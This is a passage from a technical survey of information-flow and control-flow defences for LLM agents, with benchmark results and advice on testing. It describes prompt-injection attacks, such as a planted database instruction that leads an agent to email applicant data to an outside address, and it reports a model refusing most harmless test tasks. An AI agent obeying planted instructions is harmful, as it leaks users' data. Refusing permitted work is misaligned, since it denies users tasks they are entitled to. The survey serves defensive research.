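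Santos-Grueiro tested CXI on 400 coding tasks. The agents completed 231 safely, and no call ran without the required authority. Of the other 169 tasks, 73 failed because the system couldn't parse the model's output, and 61 because the proposed change received no approval. In the remaining 35, the approved action ran but didn't complete the task.

A correctly built gate should allow zero unauthorised calls, since CXI defines "unauthorised" by the rules that the gate enforces. A result of zero therefore gives some assurance about the code but doesn't show that the rules were right. An audit of the project's own policies for 24 kinds of action initially found 18 problems, nine of them serious, including missing limits on where released values could go. All the guarantees also depend on complete mediation, which requires every route to an outside effect to pass through the gate. A forgotten shell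 or a second network library would bypass CXI just as it would bypass FIDES.

A smaller test supports checking more than each argument's source. Santos-Grueiro built simplified versions of other defences and tested them on 20 attack cases. Tracking the source of each argument according to its role stopped 12, and restricting each field without keeping a ledger of calls stopped 10. CXI stopped all 20. The cases illustrate particular weaknesses that CXI was designed to fix, so they don't show how common those weaknesses are in practice.

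### What an agent's choices reveal

An agent can reveal a secret without moving any data. In the earlier example, the clinic can infer a diagnosis just from being contacted. Explicit secrecy, the confidentiality property that Costa and colleagues use for FIDES, does not rule out such leaks.

The property compares only runs that take the same steps, so it covers a tool that copies a private record into a public folder, but not the decision to contact the clinic. The formal argument also assumes that the model always gives the same output for the same input, but deployed models often don't.

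The definition also treats the arguments of a tool call as part of the step, so taken literally it would not cover a secret that the model read and then typed into a message. FIDES's policy checks do cover that case, because everything the model writes carries the context label.

Untrusted data can influence an agent's choices in the same indirect way. Cai and colleagues describe a search result that contains a false company procedure. After reading it, the agent sends its research to an outside address instead of continuing with the user's task. The message contains the user's research and none of the attacker's text, so a system that looks for copied text would not flag it.

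NeuroTaint looks for this kind of influence in records of completed runs. It first checks whether a tool call contains words or ideas from an untrusted source. If not, it replaces the source with neutral text, such as a note that the search found nothing, and uses a language model to judge whether the agent would still have made the call. If the answer is no, NeuroTaint reports that the source influenced the call. It also saves labels alongside stored data so it can trace influence across sessions.

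Cai and colleagues built a benchmark of 400 scenarios, 200 of which contain a flow from an untrusted source to a sensitive tool. In 40 of those 200, the source affects only the agent's decision. NeuroTaint detected 37 of these 40 flows, and a baseline based on FIDES detected 17. Across all 200 flows, NeuroTaint detected 187 and the baseline 108. NeuroTaint raised 16 false alarms and the baseline 106.

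The comparison is a poor measure of FIDES itself. The baseline looks for known paths from a source to a tool, whereas FIDES's context label covers every call the model makes after reading untrusted text. The baseline also reported no flows on four of the benchmark's 20 agent frameworks. Those four account for 40 of its 92 misses and may reflect a problem with the setup. The two systems scored almost the same on InjecAgent and ToolEmu, two benchmarks from other groups, but those benchmarks count unsafe actions and don't label flows.

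The results show that tracking copied text and known paths is not enough. They also suggest using NeuroTaint alongside a context label. The label restricts every later call, whether or not the untrusted text affected it, and an investigator could use NeuroTaint to find the calls that the text probably did affect. But NeuroTaint relies on a language model to judge the agent's decision, and the model can be wrong and gives its judgment only after the call has run.

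Costa and colleagues argue that stopping implicit flows completely would block most of an agent's useful work. They note that web browsers and TaintDroid, a system that tracked private data on Android phones, also allowed some implicit flows in order to stay useful.

SPA is only weak evidence for this reply. It tracks both explicit and implicit flows and completes far fewer tasks with its checks on, but most of its rejections came from untrusted values in tool arguments, which are explicit flows. LLMbda is evidence against the reply, since it guarantees a form of noninterference and its agent still completed most of AgentDojo's banking tasks. Those tasks mostly test who controls a payment, so they are weaker evidence about keeping secrets.

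The reply is strongest for an agent with a single conversation, where one secret restricts everything that follows. A program that handles secrets in separate conversations can continue its public work. Separate conversations don't help when the user wants the secret to determine a public action, such as booking a specialist because of a diagnosis. No design can allow that booking and also hide the reason for it from the clinic, so someone has to decide that the clinic may know.

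## Passing values from one agent to another

Developers often split a large job among several agents. An orchestrator agent deals with the user and hands parts of the job to specialists, such as a database agent and an email agent, usually through ordinary tool calls. According to Microsoft's developer documentation page *agents as tools*, the orchestrator calls a specialist the same way it would call a weather service. The specialist has its own instructions and tools. It reads only the input passed in the call and returns only its final answer.

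When one agent calls another, the calling agent (the parent) takes the place of a human user, so the called agent (the child) treats the parent's message as a trusted request. This is a problem for CaMeL, whose planning model writes its program from the user's request and assumes that the request contains no outside text. Peters-Gill and colleagues studied systems of CaMeL agents that call one another and found that an attacker can change what the whole system does even when CaMeL protects every agent in it.

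### The job applicant case

The paper's example has three CaMeL agents, all running on GPT-5.2. An orchestrator can call a database agent, which runs queries, and a notification agent, which sends emails and Slack messages. The user asks the orchestrator to send Julie a Slack message summarizing all the job applicants' information. An attacker has planted an instruction in the database to send the same information to an outside email address.

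| Value | Where it goes | Does a planning model read it? |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | The orchestrator | Yes, as a trusted request |
| A request for the applicant records | The database agent | Yes, but it contains no outside text |
| The records, with the planted instruction | A variable in the database agent's program | No |
| The database agent's answer | A variable in the orchestrator's program | No |
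| A summary by the orchestrator's quarantined model | Another variable in the orchestrator's program | No |
| A message asking for the summary to go to Julie, with the summary pasted in | The notification agent | Yes, as a trusted request |

The planted instruction remains in the summary and becomes part of the final message. The notification agent's planning model reads that message and writes a program with two calls, one that sends the Slack message and one that emails the applicants' details to the attacker. Without the planted instruction, the model writes only the Slack call. The other two agents' programs are the same in both runs.

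Peters-Gill and colleagues call it boundary laundering when untrusted data passes from one agent to another and the receiving agent treats it as trusted. The orchestrator's interpreter had recorded that the summary came from a tool, but the notification agent received only the text. Its planning model then copied the summary into its own program, where CaMeL would normally treat it as trusted text written by the planner. A policy check inside the notification agent would therefore have used the wrong label.

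The failure appears only when agents or steps are combined. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) call such failures composition-induced in *SoK*, a survey of 197 works on multi-agent security. They warn that a summary or handover can lose the record of origin that a later decision needs, even when each exchange between agents is valid.

### Why protecting each agent is not enough

Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove a general claim about control-flow integrity, which means that an agent's tool calls always follow a plan determined by the user's request and other trusted information. They consider systems of two or more agents arranged in a tree, so that every agent except the top one has exactly one parent. If any tool in such a system returns untrusted data, the system as a whole lacks control-flow integrity, even if each agent has it individually.

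The proof depends on what they call an expressivity assumption, which has two parts:

- For any tool an agent has, some request makes the agent call that tool and return the result.
- For any two tools an agent has, some request makes the agent call one with any chosen arguments and then use the result in the arguments for the other. Either tool may be another agent, and both may be the same one.

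An agent that has the untrusted tool must have a child or a parent, because the system contains at least two agents.

If an agent has a child agent, a request can make it call a third-party tool and use the result to write the child's instructions, so the child then plans from untrusted text.

If the agent has a parent, some request makes the parent ask it for the tool's result and then call it again with instructions based on the answer. The agent then plans from text it fetched itself. In the job applicant case, the parent passes the answer to a different child, but the problem is the same.

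The argument depends almost entirely on the assumption, because it already includes a parent's ability to put tool output into a child's instructions. The proof also shows that this can happen in an ordinary arrangement of one parent and one child.

The assumption is realistic for general-purpose agents, because even an ordinary request, such as sending a colleague a summary, can produce such a message. It would not hold if parent agents could choose only from a fixed list of messages.

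The claim also doesn't cover how often attacks succeed. It requires only that at least one request lets untrusted text into a child's instructions. It treats the child's plan as dependent on that text from then on, even though the child's model may ignore an instruction planted in it.

Protecting each agent separately does stop attacks that need to change the plan of the agent that reads the hostile data. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this with a setup from *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026), in which hostile text in public data makes a database agent also query a private database. A CaMeL database agent has already written its program when the text arrives, so the text can't add a query. The attack failed in all five trials, and the agents still answered every harmless query correctly. Five trials are very few, but the result is what would be expected from CaMeL's design.

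### Separate channels for instructions and data

The remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives every call to a child agent two arguments. The `message` argument holds instructions in ordinary language, which the child's planning model reads. The `variables` argument is a dictionary, a set of named values that the planning model doesn't read. For the job applicant task, the orchestrator's call could look like this:

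```python
notification_agent(
    message="Send the provided summary to Julie on Slack.",
    variables={"summary": summarised_info},
)
```

The input to the notification agent's planning model indicates that there is a summary to send, but doesn't include its contents. The model writes a program that fetches the summary with a tool called `get_variable` and passes it to the Slack tool. The planted instruction may still reach Julie as part of the summary, but it can't add a step to the program that sends an email.

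The orchestrator's prompt tells it to put anything derived from a tool result into `variables`. A model might not comply, so the interpreter enforces two rules:

- The `message` argument must not depend on any tool output.
- Values passed through `variables` keep their tags, including their sources and permitted readers.

The rule about messages restores control-flow integrity. It makes the expressivity assumption false for a child's instructions, so neither case of the proof holds. Each child then plans only from trusted text, and replacing each call to a child with the child's program would in principle give one plan for the whole system. The rule about tags lets one agent's policy depend on where a value came from in another agent.

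Multi-CaMeL has some of the same gaps as CaMeL. Untrusted data can still determine which of two prepared messages a parent sends, which is a form of branch steering. The interpreter also misses some implicit flows, as Garby and colleagues found for CaMeL, so a message could depend on tool output undetected. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that their argument for control-flow integrity assumes the interpreter enforces the message rule perfectly, which the current one may not do. Multi-CaMeL avoids the leak through CaMeL's retry loop because it doesn't retry failed runs.

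### Attack results

To measure the effect, Peters-Gill and colleagues built MultiAgentDojo, a version of AgentDojo for groups of agents. It keeps AgentDojo's 97 user tasks and 949 attacked cases but divides each setting's tools among two to four specialist agents under an orchestrator. In Workspace, for example, one agent handles email, another the calendar and another the files. The division barely changed the difficulty: without attacks or CaMeL, the five models they tested completed an average of 71.7% of the tasks, compared with 71.0% on AgentDojo.

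The table shows the share of the 949 cases in which the attacker succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Separate protection accounts for almost all of the improvement. The remaining 0.2% is about nine successful attacks in 4,745 cases, all against two older models, and for each model the confidence intervals for separate protection and multi-CaMeL overlap. Better evidence for the protocol comes from Peters-Gill and colleagues, who examined every remaining attack and found boundary laundering each time.

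A success rate of 0.2% can still matter. Naik and colleagues estimate that an attack that works one time in 500 could leak sensitive data within five days at a company of 100 people. That works out to one attempt per person per day, which is frequent, but an attacker can plant text where many requests will retrieve it.

Peters-Gill and colleagues ran all these tests without data-flow policies, reasoning that a failure of control-flow integrity was enough to prove their point and that any choice of policies would have been arbitrary. The 0.0% means that no attack in the benchmark succeeded by changing the plan or in any other way the benchmark counts, but the values passed between agents could still have been unsafe. The tests also did not check whether preserved tags would let policies block a bad value.

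In one task from the published runs, the user asked the system to visit the websites of two people, invite one of them, Dora, to Slack, and send both some feedback. With CaMeL in each agent, the orchestrator pasted the text of each site into its message to the Slack agent, which followed a planted instruction to send a link to someone else. In a multi-CaMeL run of the same task with a different planted instruction, the attack failed, but the system took Dora's email address from her website and sent the invitation there. Anyone able to edit the site could have changed the address, and without such a policy nothing would have stopped the invitation from going to the new one.

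That run also casts some doubt on how well the benchmark measures usefulness. The user had asked for feedback based on the websites, but the orchestrator's program contained feedback praising their design and content before any agent had opened them. Peters-Gill and colleagues nevertheless describe the task as completed.

### The cost in completed tasks

Peters-Gill and colleagues also measured utility on AssetOpsBench, where an orchestrator and four specialist agents answer questions about industrial equipment. In one task, the user asks which of a chiller's sensors could help detect an overheating compressor. One agent lists the sensors, and the orchestrator passes the list as a variable to another agent, which matches sensors to faults. A language model judges the answers. They removed 29 tasks that lacked the necessary data, leaving 112.

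The next table shows by how many percentage points each step reduced task completion without attacks. Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 are the two strongest models. Fable 5's frequent refusals count as failures in the MultiAgentDojo figures.

| Benchmark | Models | Cost of CaMeL in each agent | Further cost of multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssetOpsBench | All five | 21.6 | 3.2 |
| AssetOpsBench | Two strongest | 13.4 | 0.85 |
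| MultiAgentDojo | All five | 23.5 | 8.7 |
| MultiAgentDojo | Two strongest | 14.4 | 4.1 |

Peters-Gill and colleagues call the further loss in performance modest, which is fair for the strongest models on AssetOpsBench. The average loss was 3.2 points, but individual results varied widely. GPT-4.1 lost another 16.1 points, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gained 6.3, probably by chance given so few tasks. On MultiAgentDojo, every model did worse with the protocol when refusals count as failures. GPT-4.1 fell from 38.1% to 24.7%, losing about a third of the tasks it could still complete without the protocol.

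More capable models generally lost fewer points, but not always. On AssetOpsBench, the total drop from no CaMeL to multi-CaMeL was 8.0 points for GPT-5.5 and 20.5 for Fable 5.

Most failures happened because the planning model had to commit to a program before it had any results. Using several agents adds another way for this to fail. A child agent that can't find data for the requested machine or dates may return data for a similar machine or a nearby period. A parent agent that could read the answer might detect the substitution, but a program written in advance may use the wrong data.

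### Agents that share context

Multi-CaMeL covers only trees of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues suggest that it could also work when several parents share a child, if each new parent starts a fresh conversation with it. If the child kept its history, untrusted output from one parent's job could enter the instructions for another parent's job. Agents that talk as equals or share a memory are harder to protect, because there may be no clear boundary for separating instructions from data.

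When agents share context freely, labels also spread from one agent to the next. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this without a language model in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. In the simulation, an agent that receives or forwards sensitive context takes on that context's label and never loses it. They measured the share of tool calls that either introduced a sensitive label or ran under one.

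With five working agents and four sensitive calls in a 20-call task, routing everything through an orchestrator raised this share by about 5 percentage points compared with direct communication. A ring of agents raised it by about 3. Across nine arrangements, more direct links went with less spreading, with a rank correlation of −0.96. But more links also mean more to monitor. If every agent can contact every other, *n* agents have

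*n*(*n* − 1) / 2 links,

which is 10 for five agents and 190 for 20. Gathering the sensitive tools in a few agents also reduced the spread, but no arrangement prevented it entirely.

These results apply to agents that take on the label of everything they forward. Multi-CaMeL's orchestrator doesn't take on all of these labels, because its planning model can pass on a value without reading it. The simulation suggests that this ability is especially useful for an orchestrator, since so much of the other agents' data passes through it.

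### Rules that a child cannot relax

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) takes an approach closer to that of TACIT and LACUNA. In its system, ELBA, the developer and the agents all write code in Haskell, whose types can restrict what a program does. A parent agent calls a child agent from inside its own program, and the type expected at that point limits what the child's code may do. The parent can give the child stricter limits than its own but can't loosen them.

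One example is an agent that compiles a bibliography and may write only entries from DBLP, a database of computer science papers, to a file. The agent can read a search result and include it in a child agent's prompt, and the child then decides how to continue. Multi-CaMeL would forbid this because the child's instructions would depend on tool output. ELBA allows it because the child's program must still pass the same type check. The child might follow a hostile instruction in the search result, but it still couldn't write an invented entry to the file.

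ELBA limits what a misled child agent can do, while multi-CaMeL tries to keep the child from being misled. ELBA's children can adapt to what they read, but the protection is only as good as the policy in the types. ELBA also requires the whole application, including the code that retries failed steps, to be written in the same language, which a developer can't impose on an agent that another company runs.

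### Calling another company's agent

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested systems that used CaMeL either in every agent or in none, so their attack rates don't show how often boundary laundering would work against a wrapped agent that calls an outside one. They conclude from their results that, as a general principle, data must not become more trusted just because it crosses from one agent to another. A wrapper that sends a stranger's text to an outside agent as an ordinary request breaks that principle unless the outside agent can tell which parts are untrusted.

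Microsoft's labels for MCP could carry this information, since the wrapper can mark individual arguments as untrusted and the receiving server can read the marks. But the outside agent also has to keep the marked text away from its planning model, or apply the label to everything the model does after reading it. The caller can enforce only its own half of multi-CaMeL, by keeping tool output out of the instructions it sends.

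Microsoft's FIDES documentation for Agent Framework gives no rule for passing labels into a called agent. According to the documentation, quarantined agents that work through several steps are feasible but not in the current release.

Restrictions can also get lost when the outside agent is honest and checks everything it receives. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, give the example of a user who allows an agent to send one particular summary to Alice. The agent's software records this correctly but then issues a credential that simply permits sending mail. The mail service can verify the credential and still send the summary to Bob, because nobody told it about the limits on recipient and content. Zhou and Zhang state the requirement as

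effects the controls allow ⊆ effects the user's policy allows

where the controls include every credential and check along the way. For a call to an outside agent, either the caller has to enforce the limits before sending anything, or the other side has to receive the limits and enforce them.

Some limits can't be checked one agent at a time. In another of their examples, a user authorises the purchase of one item, and the orchestrator permits two purchasing agents to buy one each. Both stay within their own limits, but together they can buy two. Preserving labels on the data wouldn't prevent this. The agents need a shared record in which one agent reserves the purchase before making it, so that the other can't make it too.

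## Testing an installation and choosing between the designs

Published results describe how these systems behaved with tools, labels and policies that researchers chose. A company that installs one has its own tools and writes its own policies, so it has to test the combination itself. The research supports five checks. Their order matters, because a mistake in an early check makes the later results misleading:

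1. Run the agent with the policy checks logging violations but blocking nothing.
2. List every exit through which a value can leave the tracked environment.
3. Measure how many ordinary tasks the agent completes with enforcement off and on.
4. Repeat the tasks with attacks.
5. Count how often the agent has to ask a person for approval.

### The dry run and the list of exits

In Agent Framework, a developer starts a dry run by setting `enable_policy_enforcement` to false. The developer can then work out whether the label, the policy or the agent caused each violation in the log. However, a dry run may not log violations, because one entry in Microsoft's documentation describes the log as a record of blocked calls and calls sent for approval, and a dry run produces neither. It makes sense to start with a call that is certain to break a rule and check whether it appears in the log.

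The wrapper's log can't show calls that bypass the wrapper, so the developer also needs a list of exits. The list should cover text returned to the planning model, answers to the user, errors and retries, deliberate releases, shells, memory and other agents. For each exit, the developer records which component carries the label across. If none does, the safe choices are to close the exit or to treat whatever comes back through it as untrusted and secret. Records from the outside services help find gaps. For example, if the mail server sent a message that doesn't appear in the wrapper's log, the agent has an unguarded route to email.

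### Measuring useful work

The third check compares three versions of the agent: the original, the new design with enforcement off, and the new design with enforcement on. Restructuring an agent can reduce task completion even without enforcement, and comparing only the first and last versions would not separate the two effects. In the FIDES tests with o1, restructuring reduced task completion by 6 percentage points, and enforcement reduced it by another 17.

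All three versions should have the same model, tasks and tool descriptions. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that AgentDojo's descriptions lack the return schemas that CaMeL needs. They added the schemas before testing because the missing documentation would have affected the results.

The test tasks should be as long as the real work. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* reports that CaMeL's programs for AgentDojo average only 4.9 tool calls. In simulations by Gregory and colleagues, avoidable label spread increased as tasks grew from 4 to 20 calls, except where all agents could contact each other directly. A benchmark of short tasks may therefore understate the problems labels cause in a long job.

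The choice of policy can matter as much as the choice of system. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested two policies on AgentDojo's standard GPT-4o agent, using the same enforcement software and a filter that limits which tools the agent can use. The agent completed 83.7% of tasks with the filter alone, 62.5% with the filter and a policy based on the origin of each piece of data, and 33.2% with the filter and the FIDES label policy. The 33.2% is probably a poor estimate of how the full FIDES system would perform, since the standard agent doesn't appear to have had FIDES's hidden variables.

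Small samples can't detect small losses. Even with AgentDojo's 97 tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues report a 95% margin of ±8.6 points for GPT-4.1. Running each task several times reduces the noise from the model but doesn't make the tasks more representative.

### Running attacks

Testers should also run the attacks with enforcement off to measure their baseline success rate. Attacks that misuse a call the legitimate plan already includes are the most useful for testing labels, and about a third of AgentDojo's banking attacks do this.

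Some tests should include no injected instructions, because outsiders can also get private information from an agent through ordinary-looking requests, such as an invitation to contribute to a shared document. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) studied these attacks in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*. Their new methods extracted 43.8% to 75.6% of the protected items when the defence was written into the agent's prompt. Their wrapper-style system, FlowSeal, checks every call that writes or shares data, and reduced leaks to between 0% and 3.3% across their tests. It completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defences. They also tested it on live Gmail and Notion accounts through MCP, where one kind of attack leaked no items, compared with 34.7% under an earlier defence.

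Adaptive attackers, who revise their text until it works, have beaten most of the defences tested in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) and several in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026). Many of these defences had stopped nearly all of a fixed set of attacks. An adaptive search that finds no successful attack doesn't prove that a defence is safe either. In *RAISED* (2026), a paper on training models to resist injection, the search never succeeded against most of the defended models it tried. It therefore had no successes to learn from and couldn't improve, and the paper doesn't claim adaptive robustness.

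These results mainly concern defences that depend on a model's judgment. Rewording an email doesn't change the label a wrapper puts on it, so tests of a label system should focus on missing labels, unguarded exits, overly broad endorsements and harmful choices that the policy allows.

### Counting approvals

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, propose two ways to count approvals. The human-in-the-loop load is the total number of approvals needed across all successfully completed tasks. TCR@*k* is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with at most *k* approvals each:

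TCR@*k* = (tasks completed with at most *k* approvals) / (all tasks)

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks. It completes 50 with no approvals, 20 with one approval each and 10 with three each, and fails the other 20. Then TCR@0 is 50%, TCR@1 is 70%, TCR@3 is 80%, and the load is 20 + 30 = 50 approvals.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual comparison between protected and unprotected agents is uneven. It sets a protected agent that gets no approvals against an unprotected one that never has to ask, though real products often ask before every consequential call. They gave every agent in their AgentDojo tests a way to ask. The basic agent asked before each consequential call, and the others asked only when a call broke a policy. These are the results with o3-mini:

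| Agent | Completed with no approvals | Approvals across completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, without labels | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Basic, with labels | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | About 17 |

Prudentia is FIDES with a planning model that knows the labels and rules. Counting approvals is useful when someone is available to give them. For an agent that works overnight with nobody to ask, the relevant measure is TCR@0, the task completion rate with no approvals. The approval load can also mislead because it excludes failed tasks, so an agent that fails the tasks needing the most approvals appears to need fewer. *SPIDES* (2026) reports TCR@*k* for browser agents running on five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5.

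Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a document instead of approving each action. If an email contains a to-do list with ten consequential items, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But the user then has to notice anything hostile in the email before the agent acts on it. For secrets, the user still has to approve each release separately, because Kolluri and colleagues consider declassifying a whole document too dependent on the situation.

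Both measures assume that people approve legitimate calls and stop malicious ones. A company should test this assumption too, since people who see many requests may stop reading them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. It also recommends testing whether reviewers notice serious mistakes by showing them harmless proposals that contain such mistakes and blocking the actions before they take effect.

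### Reading a zero

A test with no successful attacks still leaves room for some to succeed. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the underlying rate. If a share *p* of *n* attacks succeeded, the upper end of the interval is

( *p* + *z*²/2*n* + *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²) ) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* = 1.96 for a 95% interval. When *p* = 0, the square root reduces to *z*/2*n* and the formula simplifies to

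*z*² / (*n* + *z*²)

With *z*² ≈ 3.84, the results for multi-CaMeL (0 of 949 for each model) and TACIT's `Classified` container (0 of 131 for each model) are:

- 3.84 / (949 + 3.84) ≈ 0.0040, or 0.4%
- 3.84 / (131 + 3.84) ≈ 0.028, or 2.8%

A rate of 0.4% is one success in 250 attempts. Naik and colleagues give an example in which half that rate leads to a leak within five days. Lowering the upper limit to 0.1% would require about 3,840 test cases without a success.

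The calculation assumes that the cases are independent, but many are related. Of TACIT's 131 trials, 120 combine the same 12 tasks with the same 10 injections. Garby and colleagues ran each pair of task and attack three times but based their intervals on the number of pairs, not runs. Their agent Randori resisted the harder banking attacks in all 141 runs with two of the models. Those runs covered 47 pairs, so the upper limit on the attack success rate is 7.6%. Treating the runs as independent would have given 2.7%.

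The interval also applies only to attacks like the ones in the test, so it doesn't cover an attack through a tool missing from the benchmark.

### When the model hides the defence

In Peters-Gill and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, no attack on GPT-5.5 succeeded in 949 cases, even without CaMeL. None succeeded with CaMeL either, so the comparison can't measure how much protection CaMeL adds. The researchers warn that GPT-5.5's result may reflect the particular attacks in the benchmark, and that stronger adaptive attacks could still succeed.

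Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks. The researchers suspect that it recognised features of a prompt injection test and became cautious. Refusing a task lowers an agent's utility and may also prevent an attack, for reasons unrelated to the defence. In another of their results, Fable 5 completed 67 of the harmless tasks (69.1%) without CaMeL. Those completions and the 52 refusals add up to more than 97, so the refusals may come from more than one version of the system.

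A company can avoid some of these problems by reporting refusals separately and including a model that the attacks do affect. It can also tell the model to obey instructions it finds in data, as Kravchenko and colleagues did when they tested APPA.

### What the proofs assume

If a test finds no successful attacks, that result applies only to the cases tested. A security proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, including attacks nobody has thought of, but it doesn't show that a particular installation meets those assumptions.

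| System | What the formal argument establishes | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| FIDES | Explicit secrecy, and rules about which calls may run | Correct labels and policies; trusted user, model and tool descriptions; a model that always gives the same output for the same input |
| Multi-CaMeL | Untrusted data can't add steps to any agent's plan | Agents arranged in a tree; trusted tool descriptions; an interpreter that catches every dependence on tool output |
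| LLMbda | Noninterference, except through whether a program finishes | Correctly labelled sources; tools simulated inside the program; checks in the tools to turn the theorem into protection |
| TACIT | Soundness of the type system underlying capture checking | A correct compiler; a further proof for safe mode; correctly written library functions |

LLMbda has the strongest result, though it doesn't limit how much a program endorses. The proof linking its interpreter to the mathematical model also assumes that each LLM reply is an independent random draw that depends only on the conversation so far. A hosted LLM with memory across conversations could break that assumption.

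FlowSeal has a nonzero leak rate despite its security proof. Shim and colleagues prove that their lattice prevents secret data from moving to a less protected place, but a language model still judges whether a proposed message reveals a protected record, and the proof can't make that judgment reliable.

### The designs side by side

The table uses FIDES, CaMeL and TACIT as the main examples of a wrapper, a tracking interpreter and typed code.

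| | Wrapper | Tracking interpreter | Typed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to the existing agent | Add code around tool calls | Replace the loop with a planner and an interpreter | Attach an MCP server and turn off tools that could get around it |
| What each third-party tool must supply | Labels for results and a rule for calls | Labels, a rule, a return schema and an adapter | A typed interface showing what is protected and which capabilities calls need |
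| Granularity of labels | The whole context and each hidden variable | Every value in the program | Protected or unprotected; no integrity labels |
| What the planning model sees | Visible results and the names of hidden ones | The request and tool descriptions | Ordinary results, with placeholders for protected values |
| Replanning after reading data | Yes, but with a stricter context label | Only through branches written in advance | Yes, between programs |
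| Cost | Extra model calls for hidden text; blocked tasks | Extra model calls; schemas and policies; blocked tasks | Typed interfaces; compilation and some retries |
| Strength of guarantee | Explicit secrecy, in a formal model of the loop | A fixed plan in CaMeL; noninterference in LLMbda | Compiler-enforced purity for protected data, without a full proof |
| Exits left open | Unwrapped tools, answers to the user, the agent's choice of action | In CaMeL, retries, some implicit flows and the choice of branch | External commands, timing, actions that unprotected text suggests |

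According to *Operationalizing CaMeL*, using two models roughly doubles the number of model calls, and a task that examines ten emails can take more than ten seconds. The paper suggests reusing plans for repeated requests and replacing some model calls with ordinary parsers, which together halved token use and delay in the best internal tests. It also suggests combining many items in one prompt. This saves money but loses some of CaMeL's precision, because one hostile receipt in a batch of 100 could affect the amounts extracted from the others.

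Few of the numerical results allow a direct comparison between designs.

| Comparison | Same test? | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, FIDES and Prudentia | Yes | All are step-by-step agents, and the test assumes perfect human approval |
| FIDES and either APPA or PACE | Yes | Other teams configured FIDES |
| CaMeL and Randori | Yes, on banking tasks | There are only 16 tasks, and Randori enforces fewer policies |
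| CaMeL and TypeGuard | Yes, on Slack tasks | There are only 21 tasks |
| CaMeL and TACIT | Same tasks and models, but separate runs | The CaMeL figures come from its own paper |
| FIDES and CaMeL planning | Yes, on computer-use tasks | The test left out both systems' data policies |
| FIDES and TACIT | No | Their tests used different models and rules |

TypeGuard is a Haskell implementation of the language-based approach that Zhou and colleagues proposed. Garby and colleagues report that it completed 8 of 21 Slack tasks with policies on, and that CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions. A difference of one task is too small to favour either design. Garby and colleagues describe comparisons across papers as "indicative only", because the models, attacks and number of repeated runs vary.

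### Choosing a design

A wrapper makes the most sense when a company already has a working agent whose next step often depends on what it reads, as in customer support or issue triage. The company can keep its agent loop, start with a dry run and add policies one tool at a time. The main weakness is that one untrusted result can restrict the rest of the session, so the work needs to suit hidden variables, short sessions or approvals. Microsoft's version of FIDES is also still experimental and, according to its documentation, available only in Python.

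A tracking interpreter suits work with predictable steps and well-documented tools, such as extracting figures from invoices and adding them to a report. The planning model can write the program without reading the invoices, and each value keeps its own label. This design also suits a company that doesn't want to send its documents to the planning model's provider.

It is much less suited to agents that operate a screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* found that programs for computer-use tasks averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches for AgentDojo. Roughly half the steps in these longer plans were fallbacks that never ran. The resulting agents kept at most 57% of the performance of the strongest ordinary agents.

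Typed code is a good choice when the main concern is keeping the contents of certain files from reaching the hosted model or an outside service, as with a coding agent working near access keys. In TACIT, the system by Odersky and colleagues, the agent can still explore a project because it can read ordinary results and write a new program after each one. The company needs someone who can write and review the typed interfaces. TACIT alone is a poor choice for preventing unwanted payments, because it doesn't track whether an instruction or account number came from a stranger.

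Some agents need none of these systems. Microsoft recommends ordinary tool calls when all the data comes from one trusted source and all the output goes to one trusted place, or when the worst possible result is a wrong answer. At the other extreme, no design can safely automate a request to do whatever an unknown document says. The system from Costa and colleagues can restrict the agent's actions after it reads the document, but a person must still decide, or a fixed rule must specify, which instructions are legitimate.

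### Combining them

The two designs can be combined so that each handles what the other misses. A company could keep its step-by-step agent behind a wrapper and give the agent a tracking interpreter as one of its tools. The interpreter would label the values inside each program, and the wrapper would label whatever the program returned. The wrapper's policies would also have to apply to calls made from inside the program.

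TACIT could fit into a wrapped agent in a similar way. Its `Classified` containers would protect the secret files, and the wrapper would add the integrity labels that TACIT lacks. A sandbox around the program would limit the damage from a fault in the compiler or an external command.

*Flowsh* (2026) extends information-flow control into the shell, where an ordinary wrapper can't follow the data. In one set of tests, completed runs on knowledge tasks took 25% longer and used 55% more tokens than with a less restrictive baseline. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, completed runs took 34% longer and used 24% more tokens. These averages leave out runs that didn't finish, so they don't show the full effect of restrictions that stop a task.

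Every combination needs a rule for converting labels. TACIT can mark a file as protected but can't record that only Alex and Priya may read it. If TACIT passed the file's contents to a tool outside its container, the wrapper would have to get the list of readers from somewhere else or assume that nobody else may see the contents. The company would then have to repeat all five checks on the combined system, because testing each part alone wouldn't cover the conversion.
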